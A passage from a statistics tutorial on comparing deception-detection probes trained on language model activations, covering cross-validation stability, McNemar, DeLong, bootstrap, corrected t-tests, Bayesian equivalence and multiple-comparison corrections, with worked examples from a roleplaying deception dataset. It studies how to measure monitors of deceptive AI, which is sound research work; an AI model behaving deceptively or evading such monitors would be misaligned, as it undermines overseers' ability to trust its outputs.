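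An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes its performance on new examples. Write h(z, D) for the loss on a new example z of a probe trained on D. For a comparison, h is A's loss minus B's. Let D′ be the same training set with one example replaced by a fresh one. The mean-square stability is

E[(h(z, D) − h(z, D′))²],

averaged over which example is replaced. Bayle and colleagues use a weaker version called loss stability, which first subtracts from h the probe's average loss over all new examples. A change that raises the loss by the same amount everywhere then doesn't count. Their condition is that loss stability shrinks faster than σ_h²/n, where σ_h² is the variance across examples of the loss averaged over training sets. For a fixed number of folds, such as five or ten, they also prove the result under a weaker condition.

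A logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights plausibly meets the condition. The penalty gives the quantity being minimised a single, sharply curved minimum, so one example out of n can move the weights by at most order 1/n. The squared change in log-loss is then of order 1/n², which shrinks faster than 1/n. This argument requires the penalty to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. In most standard software, keeping C fixed makes the penalty weaker relative to the data as n grows, so the argument no longer guarantees stability. With thousands of activations and a few hundred dialogues, a large C, which means a weak penalty, could make the probe quite unstable.

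Pipeline B is more doubtful because it keeps only the 16 best-separating latents, so a tiny change in the ranking can swap one latent for another. If the SAE had 131,072 latents, all independent noise, the average gap between the 16th and 17th latents on the roleplaying set would be about 0.015 standard errors of the class difference. Replacing one dialogue typically moves a latent's class difference by 0.05 to 0.13 standard errors, so a single replacement would often change the selection.

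This matters less if a few latents clearly separate the classes, or if the latents near the cut-off respond to the same concept and give similar predictions. Stability depends on the losses, not on which latents the pipeline keeps. A team can check stability by replacing a few training dialogues at a time, rerunning the selection and counting how many predictions change.

Bayle and colleagues tested their method with ten folds on data from particle physics and flight delays, using 500 training sets for each sample size from 700 to 11,000. With well-regularised models, their intervals had close to 95% coverage even at 700 examples, and their tests had false-alarm rates below 5%. When they weakened the regularisation of a neural network and allowed deeper trees in a random forest, the false-alarm rate rose above 5% for every test they tried except one based on a single train/test split.

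Bayle and colleagues still got good confidence intervals for the same unstable models when they assessed each one separately. The comparison tests failed because two models often make the same errors, so subtracting one loss from the other removes much of the variation between examples. The instability is then large compared with the variation that remains. When a team compares feature sets, a method that worked for each pipeline's own score may therefore not be reliable for the difference between the scores.

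These experiments do not cover hard feature selection or samples as small as the roleplaying set. In the simulation by Bates and colleagues with 90 examples, the usual intervals were much too narrow, so they may also be too narrow for other small samples.

### How both results can be true

The impossibility theorem rules out a variance estimator that is unbiased for every distribution at a fixed sample size. Bayle and colleagues require only that, for stable algorithms, the ratio of the estimated variance to the true variance approaches 1 as n grows. An estimator can meet this requirement even if it is slightly biased at every sample size.

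The two results also concern different variances. Bengio and Grandvalet study how far the cross-validated score is from the expected error over all training sets. Bayle and colleagues study how far it is from the average true error of the K fitted models. If an unlucky sample makes all five probes worse, this counts as error in the first case, but in the second case the average true error rises too. The usual interval may therefore be valid for the five fitted probes but too narrow for claim 2.

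O'Connell and Speiser's theory shows how much is missing for claim 2. Each example affects the score once when it is tested and again through the probes it helps to train. Let V be the variance of the first effect, T the variance of the second, scaled by the size of the training set, and U the covariance between the two. For K-fold cross-validation with a reasonably stable model,

Var(score) ≈ (V + T + 2U)/n.

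The usual formula estimates V/n and omits (T + 2U)/n. Collecting more data shrinks both by the same factor, so the relative error may not disappear. T and U vanish in large samples if the team reports the same smooth loss that the model was trained to minimise, such as log-loss for an unpenalised logistic regression. This happens because the expected loss barely changes when the weights move slightly from its minimum. There is no such guarantee for AUROC. The usual formula can also overestimate the variance, because U can be negative.

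The approximation doesn't depend on K. Each example has the same total weight in training whatever the number of folds, so the covariances due to overlap between training sets add up to about the same amount. O'Connell and Speiser show that it is therefore misleading to say, as people often do, that more folds increase the variance because the training sets overlap more.

A team can also get an unbiased variance estimate by using smaller training sets. *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators* (Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues, 2013) proves that one exists if n ≥ 2g + 2, where g is the size of each training set. The estimate applies to the average error over all possible splits of that size. The condition leaves room for two training sets, each with its own test example, that share no data. Multiplying the two test errors gives an unbiased estimate of μ²,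 and the lack of such an estimate was the obstacle in the impossibility proof.

With 287 dialogues, g can be at most 142. K-fold cross-validation always trains on at least half of the data, so it never meets the condition. The unbiased estimate applies to pipelines trained on 142 dialogues, and their ranking may differ from that of pipelines trained on all 287. The method of Bates and colleagues also avoids the theorem by training extra models on less data, but it leaves out only one more fold.

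### Class balance in leave-one-out

Leave-one-out cross-validation has no noise from the choice of split, since there is only one way to hold out each example in turn. O'Connell and Speiser find that, under reasonable conditions, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme for scores that are averages over individual examples. But it can badly distort AUROC, as Austin, Pe'er and Korem showed in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024).

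Holding out a dialogue changes the class balance of the other 286. If the held-out dialogue is deceptive, 202 of the others (70.6%) are deceptive, compared with 203 (71.0%) if it is honest. A probe that finds no useful signal predicts something close to the share of deceptive dialogues in its training set, so it gives honest dialogues slightly higher scores than deceptive ones. Each test fold contains only one dialogue, so the team has to pool the scores from all 287 probes to compute an AUROC. Even a difference of 0.35 percentage points can decide the order of the pooled scores, and a probe that always predicts the training average gets an AUROC of 0.

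In simulations with random features and labels, regularised logistic regression had a mean AUROC of 0.23 (standard deviation 0.13), where a fair method would average 0.5. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48. Austin and colleagues corrected the class balance by removing one random training example from the class opposite to that of the held-out example, after which logistic regression's average was no longer distinguishable from 0.5. On 49 real datasets, the correction raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. The bias was largest on hard datasets, some of which had an AUROC of 0 before the correction. In four published medical analyses that the researchers repeated, the gain was smaller, between 0.005 and 0.021.

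The bias is worse for models with stronger regularisation, whose predictions stay closer to the training average. If raw activations need a stronger penalty than SAE features, leave-one-out could make the SAE features look better when the two are equally good. The bias can also lead a team that tunes C by leave-one-out to choose too weak a penalty.

Larger folds reduce the problem but do not always remove it. A pooled AUROC is still biased if the class balance differs slightly between training sets, which is unavoidable when 84 honest dialogues are split into five folds. Computing the AUROC within each fold avoids this bias because the same probe scores every dialogue in the fold.

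Another solution is leave-pair-out, which holds out one honest and one deceptive dialogue at a time and checks which scores higher. On the roleplaying set, every training set then contains 83 honest and 202 deceptive dialogues. This takes 17,052 fits, which is feasible for a linear probe with fixed settings. If pipeline B has to choose among its 80 settings for every pair, it needs 401 fits per pair, or nearly seven million in total, so the within-fold AUROC is more practical for a tuned pipeline.

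## Paired tests for two pipelines

When two pipelines score the same dialogues, a paired test first subtracts their scores on each dialogue, which cancels the shared effect of that dialogue's difficulty. Checking whether the confidence intervals for their AUROCs overlap is far too strict, because it ignores this pairing.

Write a_i and b_i for the scores of two probes on dialogue i, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If σ_A and σ_B are their standard deviations across dialogues and ρ is the correlation between them, the average difference over n independent dialogues has the variance

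Var(b̄ − ā) = (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)/n.

An unpaired test leaves out the covariance term. When both standard deviations equal σ, the variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, so a correlation of 0.8 makes it 80% smaller than the unpaired variance of 2σ²/n. Without pairing, the team would need five times as many dialogues for the same precision. At this correlation, a paired test gives a significant result once the gap exceeds 1.2 standard errors of a single score, whereas the two scores' separate 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors.

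The choice of paired test depends on the claim. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists four sources of random variation in a comparison: the choice of test examples, the choice of training examples, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels. Comparing two trained probes on a held-out set does not measure the variation from training, so it supports only claim 1, about two finished probes. Claim 2, about pipelines, requires training each pipeline several times.

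### McNemar's test

Suppose the team trained both probes on other material, as Apollo did, so all 287 roleplaying dialogues can serve as a test set. The team fixed each probe's threshold beforehand and got the following results.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 234 | 6 |
| A wrong | 14 | 33 |

B is right on 248 dialogues and A on 240, a gap of 2.8 percentage points. McNemar's test ignores the 267 dialogues on which the probes are both right or both wrong, and uses only the 20 discordant ones, where exactly one probe is right. B is the correct probe on 14 of these. If the probes are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be the correct one on any discordant dialogue, so B's count follows the distribution of heads in 20 fair coin flips. The chance of 14 or more heads is 0.058, and doubling it to allow for an equally large lead for A gives p = 0.12.

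A common approximation computes (|14 − 6| − 1)²/(14 + 6) = 2.45, which is below 3.84, the 5% cut-off of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. It also gives p = 0.12. A split of 15 to 5 would have been significant, at p = 0.04.

The result is weak evidence in either direction. If 70% of all discordant dialogues really favoured B, as 14 of the 20 do here, a sample of 20 such dialogues would give a significant result only 42% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the team would need about 50 discordant dialogues, or roughly 700 dialogues in total.

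A test that treats the two accuracies as coming from separate samples gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the gap, about twice the paired value, and p = 0.35. Dietterich advises never using this test. In some of his simulations it produced too many false alarms, and on realistic data it had low power, so it often missed real differences.

McNemar's test assumes that the dialogues are independent, which fails when several of them share a scenario. It also treats both thresholds as fixed. This can mislead on the full roleplaying set, where 71% of the dialogues are deceptive and a probe that flagged everything would be right 71% of the time. Probe B could therefore get more dialogues right just by flagging more of them. The team can avoid this by running the test separately on the 203 deceptive dialogues, to compare detection rates, and on the 84 honest ones, to compare false-positive rates.

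Dietterich advises using McNemar's test for claim 2 only if researchers believe that chance variation in training is small. Even then, the probes train on only part of the data because the rest is needed for testing, and the two pipelines might rank differently if trained on all of it.

### DeLong's test for two AUROCs

McNemar's test requires right-or-wrong answers, but AUROC depends on the ranking of all the scores. DeLong's test (1988) uses this ranking to calculate a proportion for each dialogue. For a deceptive dialogue, this is the proportion of honest dialogues that score lower, and for an honest dialogue, it is the proportion of deceptive dialogues that score higher. Ties count as half. The AUROC is the average of these proportions over either the deceptive dialogues or the honest ones.

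The team does this for both probes and subtracts A's proportions from B's. Let s_u be the standard deviation of the resulting differences over the 203 deceptive dialogues and s_v the standard deviation over the 84 honest ones. The test statistic is

z = (AUROC_B − AUROC_A)/√(s_u²/203 + s_v²/84),

and the gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

For an AUROC near 0.90, the proportions typically have a standard deviation of about 0.15. If the two probes' proportions have a correlation of 0.8, s_u and s_v are both about 0.095 and the standard error of the gap is 0.012. A gap of 0.02 then gives z = 1.6 and p = 0.10. Without the pairing, the standard error would be 0.028 and p would be 0.47. The gap would be significant only if the correlation were above about 0.86. Two probes on neighbouring layers may well be that correlated, but a probe on raw activations and a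 classifier on text statistics probably would not be.

The test assumes that the dialogues are independent and that the sample is large enough for the difference in AUROC to be roughly normally distributed. The normal approximation fails when one class is tiny or both AUROCs are close to 1. Like McNemar's test, it treats the two trained probes as fixed.

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) offers a typical use for DeLong's test. Language models rated how likely their own answers were to be true and how firmly they could defend them, and the paper compared six signals of deception built from these ratings and from token probabilities. All six signals apply to the same responses, so their errors are correlated and a paired test is the natural choice. Some ratings have only ten possible values, which produces many ties, but DeLong's test allows for them.

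### Paired bootstrap and permutation

The paired bootstrap replaces DeLong's formula with resampling. The team draws 203 deceptive and 84 honest dialogues with replacement, keeping each dialogue's A and B scores together, and recomputes the gap. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form a 95% confidence interval. Resampling A's and B's scores separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

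For AUROC, the bootstrap and DeLong's test usually agree closely. The bootstrap is more useful for measures without a convenient formula, such as the detection rate at a 1% FPR. The threshold for that measure is estimated from ordinary responses. With 1,000 of them, only about ten score above the threshold, so a different sample could move it noticeably. The team should therefore resample the ordinary responses too, and recompute both pipelines' thresholds in every draw. McNemar's test cannot account for this uncertainty.

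A permutation test shows how large the gap would be if the labels "A" and "B" were interchangeable. For each dialogue, the team flips a coin and swaps the two probes' scores if it lands heads, then recomputes the gap. The team computes the p-value as it would for control runs, by counting the permuted gaps at least as large as the real one in absolute value. This procedure is the same as McNemar's exact test when the scores are right-or-wrong answers.

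The swap test can go badly wrong with raw scores. If A's scores all lie between 0.98 and 0.99 while B's are spread from 0 to 1, almost every swap moves the dialogue close to the top of B's ranking and to the bottom of A's, whether it is honest or deceptive. Replacing each probe's scores with their ranks before swapping fixes this. The null hypothesis is also stricter than equal AUROCs, because it requires the two probes' scores to be interchangeable on every dialogue. Two probes whose ROC curves cross can have the same AUROC and still violate this requirement, so the test's false-alarm rate for them may not be exactly 5%.

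### Fold differences and the ordinary t-test

For claim 2, the team trains both pipelines on several training sets and records B's score minus A's on each test set. With n differences, an average of x̄ and a standard deviation of s, the ordinary paired t-test computes

t = x̄/(s/√n)

and compares it with a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. One advantage is that the same formula works for accuracy, AUROC or any other score.

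The test is valid if the differences are independent, which a team with plenty of data can ensure. It could split 10,000 labelled responses into ten blocks of 1,000, train both pipelines on 800 responses in each block and test them on the other 200. Because the blocks share no responses, the ten differences are independent and the t-test supports claim 2 for a training size of 800. For large datasets, Dietterich describes a similar design with several separate training sets and one shared test set, which requires an analysis of variance instead.

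A set of 287 dialogues has too few to divide into ten useful blocks, so small studies use cross-validation or repeated random splits, which make the score differences between two pipelines correlated across splits. Dietterich compared five tests under these conditions. He rejected the t-test on random splits outright because of its high false-alarm rate. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation had a somewhat elevated false-alarm rate but detected real differences more often than any other test in his study. McNemar's test had a low false-alarm rate but missed more real differences.

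Many papers skip the test and report the average score with the standard deviation across folds. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, warn that this standard deviation describes how much the folds differ and is not an uncertainty interval for the average. It is also calculated for each pipeline separately, so it includes the variation in fold difficulty that pairing would remove.

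### Dietterich's 5×2 test

Dietterich's own proposal, the 5×2 test, repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. In each repetition, the team splits the dialogues in half, trains both pipelines on one half and tests them on the other, then swaps the halves. This gives two differences in score between the pipelines. Because the two training sets share no dialogues, the spread between these differences measures noise better than the spread across ten folds whose training sets overlap.

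Let d₁ and d₂ be the two differences in a repetition and d̄ their average. The variance for that repetition is s² = (d₁ − d̄)² + (d₂ − d̄)². The statistic divides the very first difference by the square root of the average of the five variances:

t = (first difference)/√((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5).

Under the null hypothesis, the test statistic roughly follows a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, so its absolute value must exceed 2.57 to be significant.

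Suppose the team obtains these differences in AUROC:

| Repetition | First half | Second half | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.00020 |
| 2 | 0.040 | −0.010 | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 0.000 | 0.030 | 0.00045 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.00000 |
| 5 | −0.005 | 0.045 | 0.00125 |

The average variance is 0.00063, its square root is 0.025, and t = 0.030/0.025 = 1.2. The numerator is the first of the ten differences, and the other nine affect only the denominator. If 0.045 had come first, t would be 1.8, and if −0.010 had come first, it would be −0.4. The order of the splits is arbitrary, so a team could reach a different conclusion by changing its random seed. Using one difference in the numerator avoids averaging correlated numbers, but it wastes information. Alpaydin later proposed a version, the combined 5×2 F test, that uses all ten in the numerator.

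In Dietterich's experiments, the 5×2 test had an acceptable false-alarm rate and slightly more power than McNemar's test, but took ten times the computation. He recommends the 5×2 test when a team can train each algorithm ten times, and McNemar's test when it can train each only once. The extra computation hardly matters for linear probes, but each probe would learn from only 143 or 144 roleplaying dialogues, so a pipeline that needs more data would look worse than it is.

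### The corrected t-test

Nadeau and Bengio kept the ordinary t-test and changed its standard error. Their derivation starts from n differences that all have variance σ² and the same correlation ρ with one another. The average of the differences has the variance

Var(x̄) = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

Shared luck does not add to the spread of the differences, so the expected value of the sample variance s² is only

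E[s²] = σ²(1 − ρ).

Dividing the first line by the second gives the factor that turns s² into an estimate of the variance of the average:

Var(x̄)/E[s²] = 1/n + ρ/(1 − ρ).

The ordinary t-test uses 1/n and drops the second term, which doesn't shrink as n grows.

The data can't supply ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio suggested setting it to the proportion of the data used for testing, n_test/(n_test + n_train). This is the correlation that overlapping test sets would produce by themselves if the choice of training examples had no influence. Then ρ/(1 − ρ) = n_test/n_train, and the corrected statistic is

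t = x̄/(s√(1/n + n_test/n_train)),

again with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

Take five repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, which give 50 differences and a test/train ratio of 1/9. Suppose the average difference is 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.040. The ordinary test gives t = 0.025/(0.040 × √0.02) = 4.42, with p below 0.0001. The corrected test gives

t = 0.025/(0.040 × √(0.02 + 0.111)) = 1.73,

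and p is about 0.09. Repeating the cross-validation forever, with the same average and standard deviation, would raise the corrected t only to 1.88. If the true correlation is the assumed 0.1, the ordinary test with 50 differences gives a false alarm about 44% of the time.

Large differences can remain significant after the correction. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) compared two standard probabilistic classifiers over ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. On their first dataset, the accuracies differed by 1.94 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points. The corrected t is −3.52 (p = 0.00065), whereas the uncorrected t would have been −12.3.

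For the roleplaying dialogues, suppose the differences in AUROC between the pipelines have a standard deviation of 0.027 across the folds of five-fold cross-validation. One run gives five differences and a test-to-training ratio of 1/4, so the average gap must exceed 0.050 to be significant. That threshold falls to 0.028 with ten runs and 0.026 with unlimited runs, which is still above the team's gap of 0.02.

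*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues, 2026) applies the corrected test to feature sets in neuroscience. The study predicted people's cognitive scores from brain scans, using either the features of large pretrained networks or simple correlations between brain regions. It ran 20 repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation for each method. In one comparison on 955 people, predictions from the BrainMass network had an average correlation of 0.452 with the actual scores, with a standard deviation of 0.092 across folds. Predictions from the simple features that BrainMass takes as input averaged 0.504, with a standard deviation of 0.088.

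The corrected test depends on the standard deviation of the paired differences, so the gap of 0.052 may be significant even though it is smaller than either method's standard deviation. With 200 differences and a ratio of 1/9, the gap is significant if the paired standard deviation is below 0.077, which requires a correlation of at least 0.63 between the two methods' fold scores. On a second dataset of 876 people, the gap was 0.036 and the correlation would have to be at least 0.84. Readers need the paired standard deviation or the test result to judge either gap, and the study reports the individual tests in an appendix.

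Bayle and colleagues left out another of Nadeau and Bengio's tests, the conservative Z-test, because Nadeau and Bengio had found that it took more computation and had less power than the corrected test. In 2004, Bouckaert and Frank added replicability as a criterion, meaning how often a test leads to the same conclusion when researchers rerun it on the same data with new random splits. The 5×2 test is less replicable than a test that averages over many splits because its result depends so heavily on its first difference.

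### The objection that the correlation is a guess

The true correlation need not equal the proportion of data in the test set. Nadeau and Bengio made that guess for random splits, whose test sets overlap. Benavoli and colleagues point out that researchers now routinely apply it to cross-validation, whose folds do not overlap within a run. The original reason for the guess doesn't apply there, and the correlation comes from the training sets.

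For a single run of K-fold cross-validation, the correction assumes a correlation of 1/K. He and Yan (2026), in *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests*, write the expected corrected variance as a multiple of the true one. If r is the true correlation between folds, the multiple is

(1 + K/(K − 1)) × (1 − r)/(1 + (K − 1)r),

which equals 1 only when r = 1/K. With ten folds and no correlation, the corrected variance is 2.1 times too large. If the differences are normally distributed, the test then gives false alarms about 1% of the time instead of 5%, and it misses many real differences. With a correlation of 0.2, the corrected variance is only 60% of the true one and the false-alarm rate is about 11%. At 0.3 the rate is about 19%, although the uncorrected test would do far worse, at 35%.

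He and Yan also found a case where no choice of variance works. They study randomised experiments in which a model ranks people by their predicted benefit from a treatment. The researchers divide the people into folds, rank each fold with a model trained on the others, and compare the treatment's effect in the top and bottom halves. If the treatment affects everyone equally, the ranking is pure noise. Each fold still helps train the models that rank the others, so the results from different folds are dependent.

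In their simplest model, the ranking uses one input, and the training data determine only whether high or low values rank first. With two folds, the distribution of the test statistic has two peaks, and with many folds it is skewed. The next table shows the correlations from their formula alongside the false-alarm rates from their simulations of 6,000 people.

| Folds | True correlation | Correlation assumed by the correction | Usual test | Corrected test | Test with the exact variance |
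|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 9.1% | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 11.2% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 15.2% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 18.7% | 9.3% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 19.3% | 12.1% | 7.7% |

The usual test here treats the individual contributions of the 6,000 people as independent. Even with the exact variance, the false-alarm rate ranges from 3.3% to 7.7%, because the cut-off still comes from a normal distribution and the statistic isn't normal. The corrected test improves the false-alarm rate but loses power. With ten folds, it detected a weak real effect 10% of the time, compared with 26% for He and Yan's own method, joint calibration. Joint calibration simulates both the noise in choosing the rankings and the noise in evaluating them, and takes the cut-off from the simulated statistics.

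Probe comparisons only partly resemble this setting. The proof requires the expected result to be zero whatever ranking is learned from the training data. Two probes meet this condition if both are at chance, as on shuffled labels or a property that the activations don't encode. So does a test of whether a single probe beats an AUROC of 0.5. A pipeline that picks one latent or layer from a short list is also close to the models in the proof, which cover a choice among finitely many candidates.

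Comparing pipelines A and B on the roleplaying set is a different case, because both detect deception well and neither probe's direction is mostly noise. He and Yan prove for their simple model that the normal approximation works once the signal is much larger than the sampling error, but also that the data can't reliably show whether a weak signal is that large. With many inputs, as in pipeline A, the distribution in their models is again close to normal, and the correction overstates the variance for three or more folds. But they did not study the gap between two good classifiers, so none of these results transfers directly. The results are a strong reason to distrust small p-values when both probes are barely above chance, and a much weaker one when both AUROCs are near 0.90.

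A team can check how much the result depends on the guess for ρ by recomputing t for several values. In the example with 50 differences, the gap is significant only if ρ is below about 0.07. A reader who knows this threshold can judge the result without having to accept the value of 0.1.

### Testing the held-out errors directly

The t-test on folds reduces 287 dialogues to five or ten numbers. Bayle and colleagues' test instead uses the cross-validated errors on individual dialogues. Each pipeline scores every dialogue with a probe that was not trained on it, and the team computes the difference in loss between the two pipelines, d_i, for each dialogue. The statistic is d̄/(s/√n), where d̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n differences.

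For right-or-wrong answers, this test is almost the same as McNemar's test on the pooled held-out predictions. With 14 dialogues favouring B and 6 favouring A, it gives 1.80, while the square root of McNemar's statistic without the continuity correction is 1.79. The theorem of Bayle and colleagues therefore justifies using McNemar's test on the pooled predictions only if the learning algorithms are stable and the claim is about the probes fitted in the folds.

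In their experiments with stable algorithms, all the tests kept their false-alarm rates below 5%, and this one consistently had more power than the t-test on folds, the 5×2 test, and the t-test on repeated splits with or without the correction. A test on a single split was valid but had much less power. Like their confidence intervals, these results may not carry over to samples as small as the roleplaying set or to pipelines that keep only a few latents.

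AUROC needs a separate theorem because it isn't an average over single dialogues. Bayle and colleagues cite one by LeDell, Petersen and van der Laan (2015), but it requires the fitted classifier to converge to a fixed rule as the data grow. That convergence is again doubtful when the pipeline selects features using a small dataset.

### Practical equivalence

The same large p-value can mean very different things. Suppose two teams each collect 50 differences from ten-fold cross-validation. The first team's differences average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and the second team's average 0.012 with a standard deviation of 0.060. Both get a corrected t of 0.55 and p = 0.58. The first team has good evidence that the pipelines hardly differ, but the second has learned very little because its differences vary so much more.

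Benavoli and colleagues add that two classifiers are practically never exactly equal, so a large enough sample will make any difference significant, however small. They recommend a Bayesian version of the corrected test that gives probabilities for differences of different sizes. The test starts from a prior distribution for the true difference, before seeing any data, and updates it with the observed differences, allowing for their correlation. With a suitable flat prior, the result is a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on x̄ and with a scale of

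s√(1/n + n_test/n_train).

This is the same distribution that the corrected t-test uses, so the arithmetic is no harder.

The team also chooses a region of practical equivalence, the range of differences too small to matter. Benavoli and colleagues use one percentage point of accuracy on either side of zero. If the team chooses 0.01 of AUROC, the three examples give these probabilities:

| Average gap | Standard deviation | p | B better by over 0.01 | Practically equal | A better by over 0.01 |
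|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.09 | 85% | 14% | 1% |
| 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.58 | 2% | 98% | under 1% |
| 0.012 | 0.060 | 0.58 | 54% | 31% | 16% |

In the first row, a conventional test finds no significant difference, yet B is probably better by a useful amount. A team that has to choose between the pipelines today should choose B.

A statistically significant result can also have no practical importance. On a dataset of hepatitis patients, Benavoli and colleagues obtained p = 0.077 from 15 of their 100 differences and p = 0.048 from all 100, although the distribution for the gap lay entirely within one percentage point of zero. The other 85 differences came from more splits of the same patients, so the p-value fell below 0.05 without any new data.

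The Bayesian test uses the same guessed correlation, so its probabilities are only as reliable as that guess. They also depend on the equivalence region, which the team should fix before seeing the results. A sensible width reflects the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If pipeline B requires running an SAE on every conversation, a gain of 0.005 may not justify the extra compute, but if two probes need the same compute, even a small gain is worth having. A team that prefers conventional tests can instead compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the region.

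### Many feature sets

Comparing six feature sets in pairs takes 15 tests. If the sets are equally good and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 54%. Comparing the six signals in the study by Asad and colleagues in pairs, for each of two models on each of two benchmarks, would take 60 tests. On average, three of these would be significant even if no signal were better than another.

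Holm's method keeps the chance of making even one false claim at or below 5%, however the comparisons are related, as long as the individual p-values are valid. The team sorts its m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The comparisons before that point count as significant.

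The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.05 × i/m, and treats the comparisons with the i smallest p-values as significant. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at 5% or less. The guarantee holds if the comparisons are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence, which is often a reasonable assumption when many feature sets are tested against one baseline.

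The number of significant differences depends on the correction used, as in the p-values Benavoli and colleagues published for two classifiers on 54 datasets. Without a correction, 19 differences are significant, while about 2.7 would be expected by chance if the classifiers were equally accurate on every dataset. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps 15, and Holm's method keeps 12 or 13; one p-value is rounded too heavily to tell which.

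Holm's method suits a paper whose conclusion would be wrong if any one of its comparisons were a false positive. Benjamini–Hochberg is better suited to screening dozens of SAEs or layers before retesting the selected ones on new data. Marraffini and colleagues combined Benjamini–Hochberg with the corrected t-test. The simplest option is to make fewer comparisons. With six feature sets, a team that names one baseline in advance makes five comparisons instead of 15.

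Neither method can make an invalid p-value valid. The uncorrected t-test in the example with 50 differences gave p below 0.0001, which would pass even Holm's strictest threshold for 60 comparisons. The team also has to count every comparison it ran, including those it left out of the paper.

The table below lists the tests by the claim each one supports. All of them require independent dialogues, and none corrects for choosing the pipelines on the same data used for the test.

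| Test | Claim | Further assumptions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | 1, right-or-wrong answers | Thresholds fixed in advance | Uses only the discordant dialogues |
| DeLong | 1, AUROC | Enough dialogues in both classes | Unreliable with a tiny class or AUROCs near 1 |
| Paired bootstrap | 1, any score | Enough dialogues in both classes | Omits any uncertainty that the team does not resample |
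| Paired permutation | 1, any score | Interchangeable scores under the null hypothesis | Needs ranks for AUROC; inexact if ROC curves cross |
| t-test on separate blocks | 2, any score | Roughly normal differences | Needs a large dataset |
| Ordinary t-test on folds or splits | 2, any score | Independent differences, which is false | Too many false alarms, and more with every repetition |
| 5×2 test | 2, any score | Roughly normal differences, reliable variance from each pair of halves | Trains on half the data; depends on the order of splits |
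| Corrected t-test | 2, any score | Correlation equal to the test share | Too strict or too lenient if the guess is wrong |
| Bayesian correlated t-test | 2, any score | The same correlation, plus a prior | Depends on the guess and on the equivalence region |
| Cross-validated errors (Bayle and colleagues) | The probes fitted in the folds | Stable algorithms, large sample | Too many false alarms with unstable feature selection |

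## Small evaluation sets

The tests for comparing pipelines A and B need enough conversations in both classes, and even a large dataset may not have them. A team that monitors a well-behaved model may have thousands of harmless conversations but only twenty deceptive ones. The team's AUROC is then hardly more precise than one computed from a hundred conversations.

### The standard error of an AUROC

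Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, wrote for radiologists comparing imaging methods, but their formula applies to any classifier. Let θ be the true AUROC, n_D the number of deceptive dialogues and n_H the number of honest ones. The standard error is

√([θ(1 − θ) + (n_D − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n_H − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)]/(n_D × n_H)).

Q₁ is the probability that two random deceptive dialogues both score higher than one random honest dialogue. Q₂ is the probability that one random deceptive dialogue scores higher than two random honest ones. A team can estimate both from its own scores. To plan a study before any scores exist, Hanley and McNeil use

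Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ),

which are exact if the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution.

Take one test fold of the roleplaying set, with 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues, and a true AUROC of 0.94. Then Q₁ is 0.8868, Q₂ is 0.9109, and the standard error is

√((0.0564 + 40 × 0.0032 + 16 × 0.0273)/697) = 0.030.

The exponential assumption makes the deceptive scores more spread out than the honest ones. If the honest scores are more spread out instead, the two classes swap roles in the formula and the standard error is 0.042. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal variance, the standard error is about 0.033.

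For larger samples, the variance is roughly (Q₁ − θ²)/n_H + (Q₂ − θ²)/n_D. Each class has its own term, so collecting more honest dialogues does nothing to the term for the deceptive ones. At an AUROC of 0.94, the formula gives:

| Deceptive dialogues | Honest dialogues | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.038 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 0.037 |
| 40 | 80 | 0.027 |

When honest dialogues greatly outnumber deceptive ones, the number of deceptive dialogues determines the precision of the estimate, so adding 20 deceptive dialogues improves it far more than adding 7,920 honest ones. With 17 examples in one class and 41 in the other, the spread of the scores affects precision about as much as the class sizes do.

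In August 2026, a researcher repeated Apollo's roleplaying experiment on five smaller open models. Single test sets with about 17 honest dialogues gave AUROCs from 0.88 to 0.97, depending on the random seed. That range is three standard errors wide, about what ten independent test sets of this size would typically span by chance alone.

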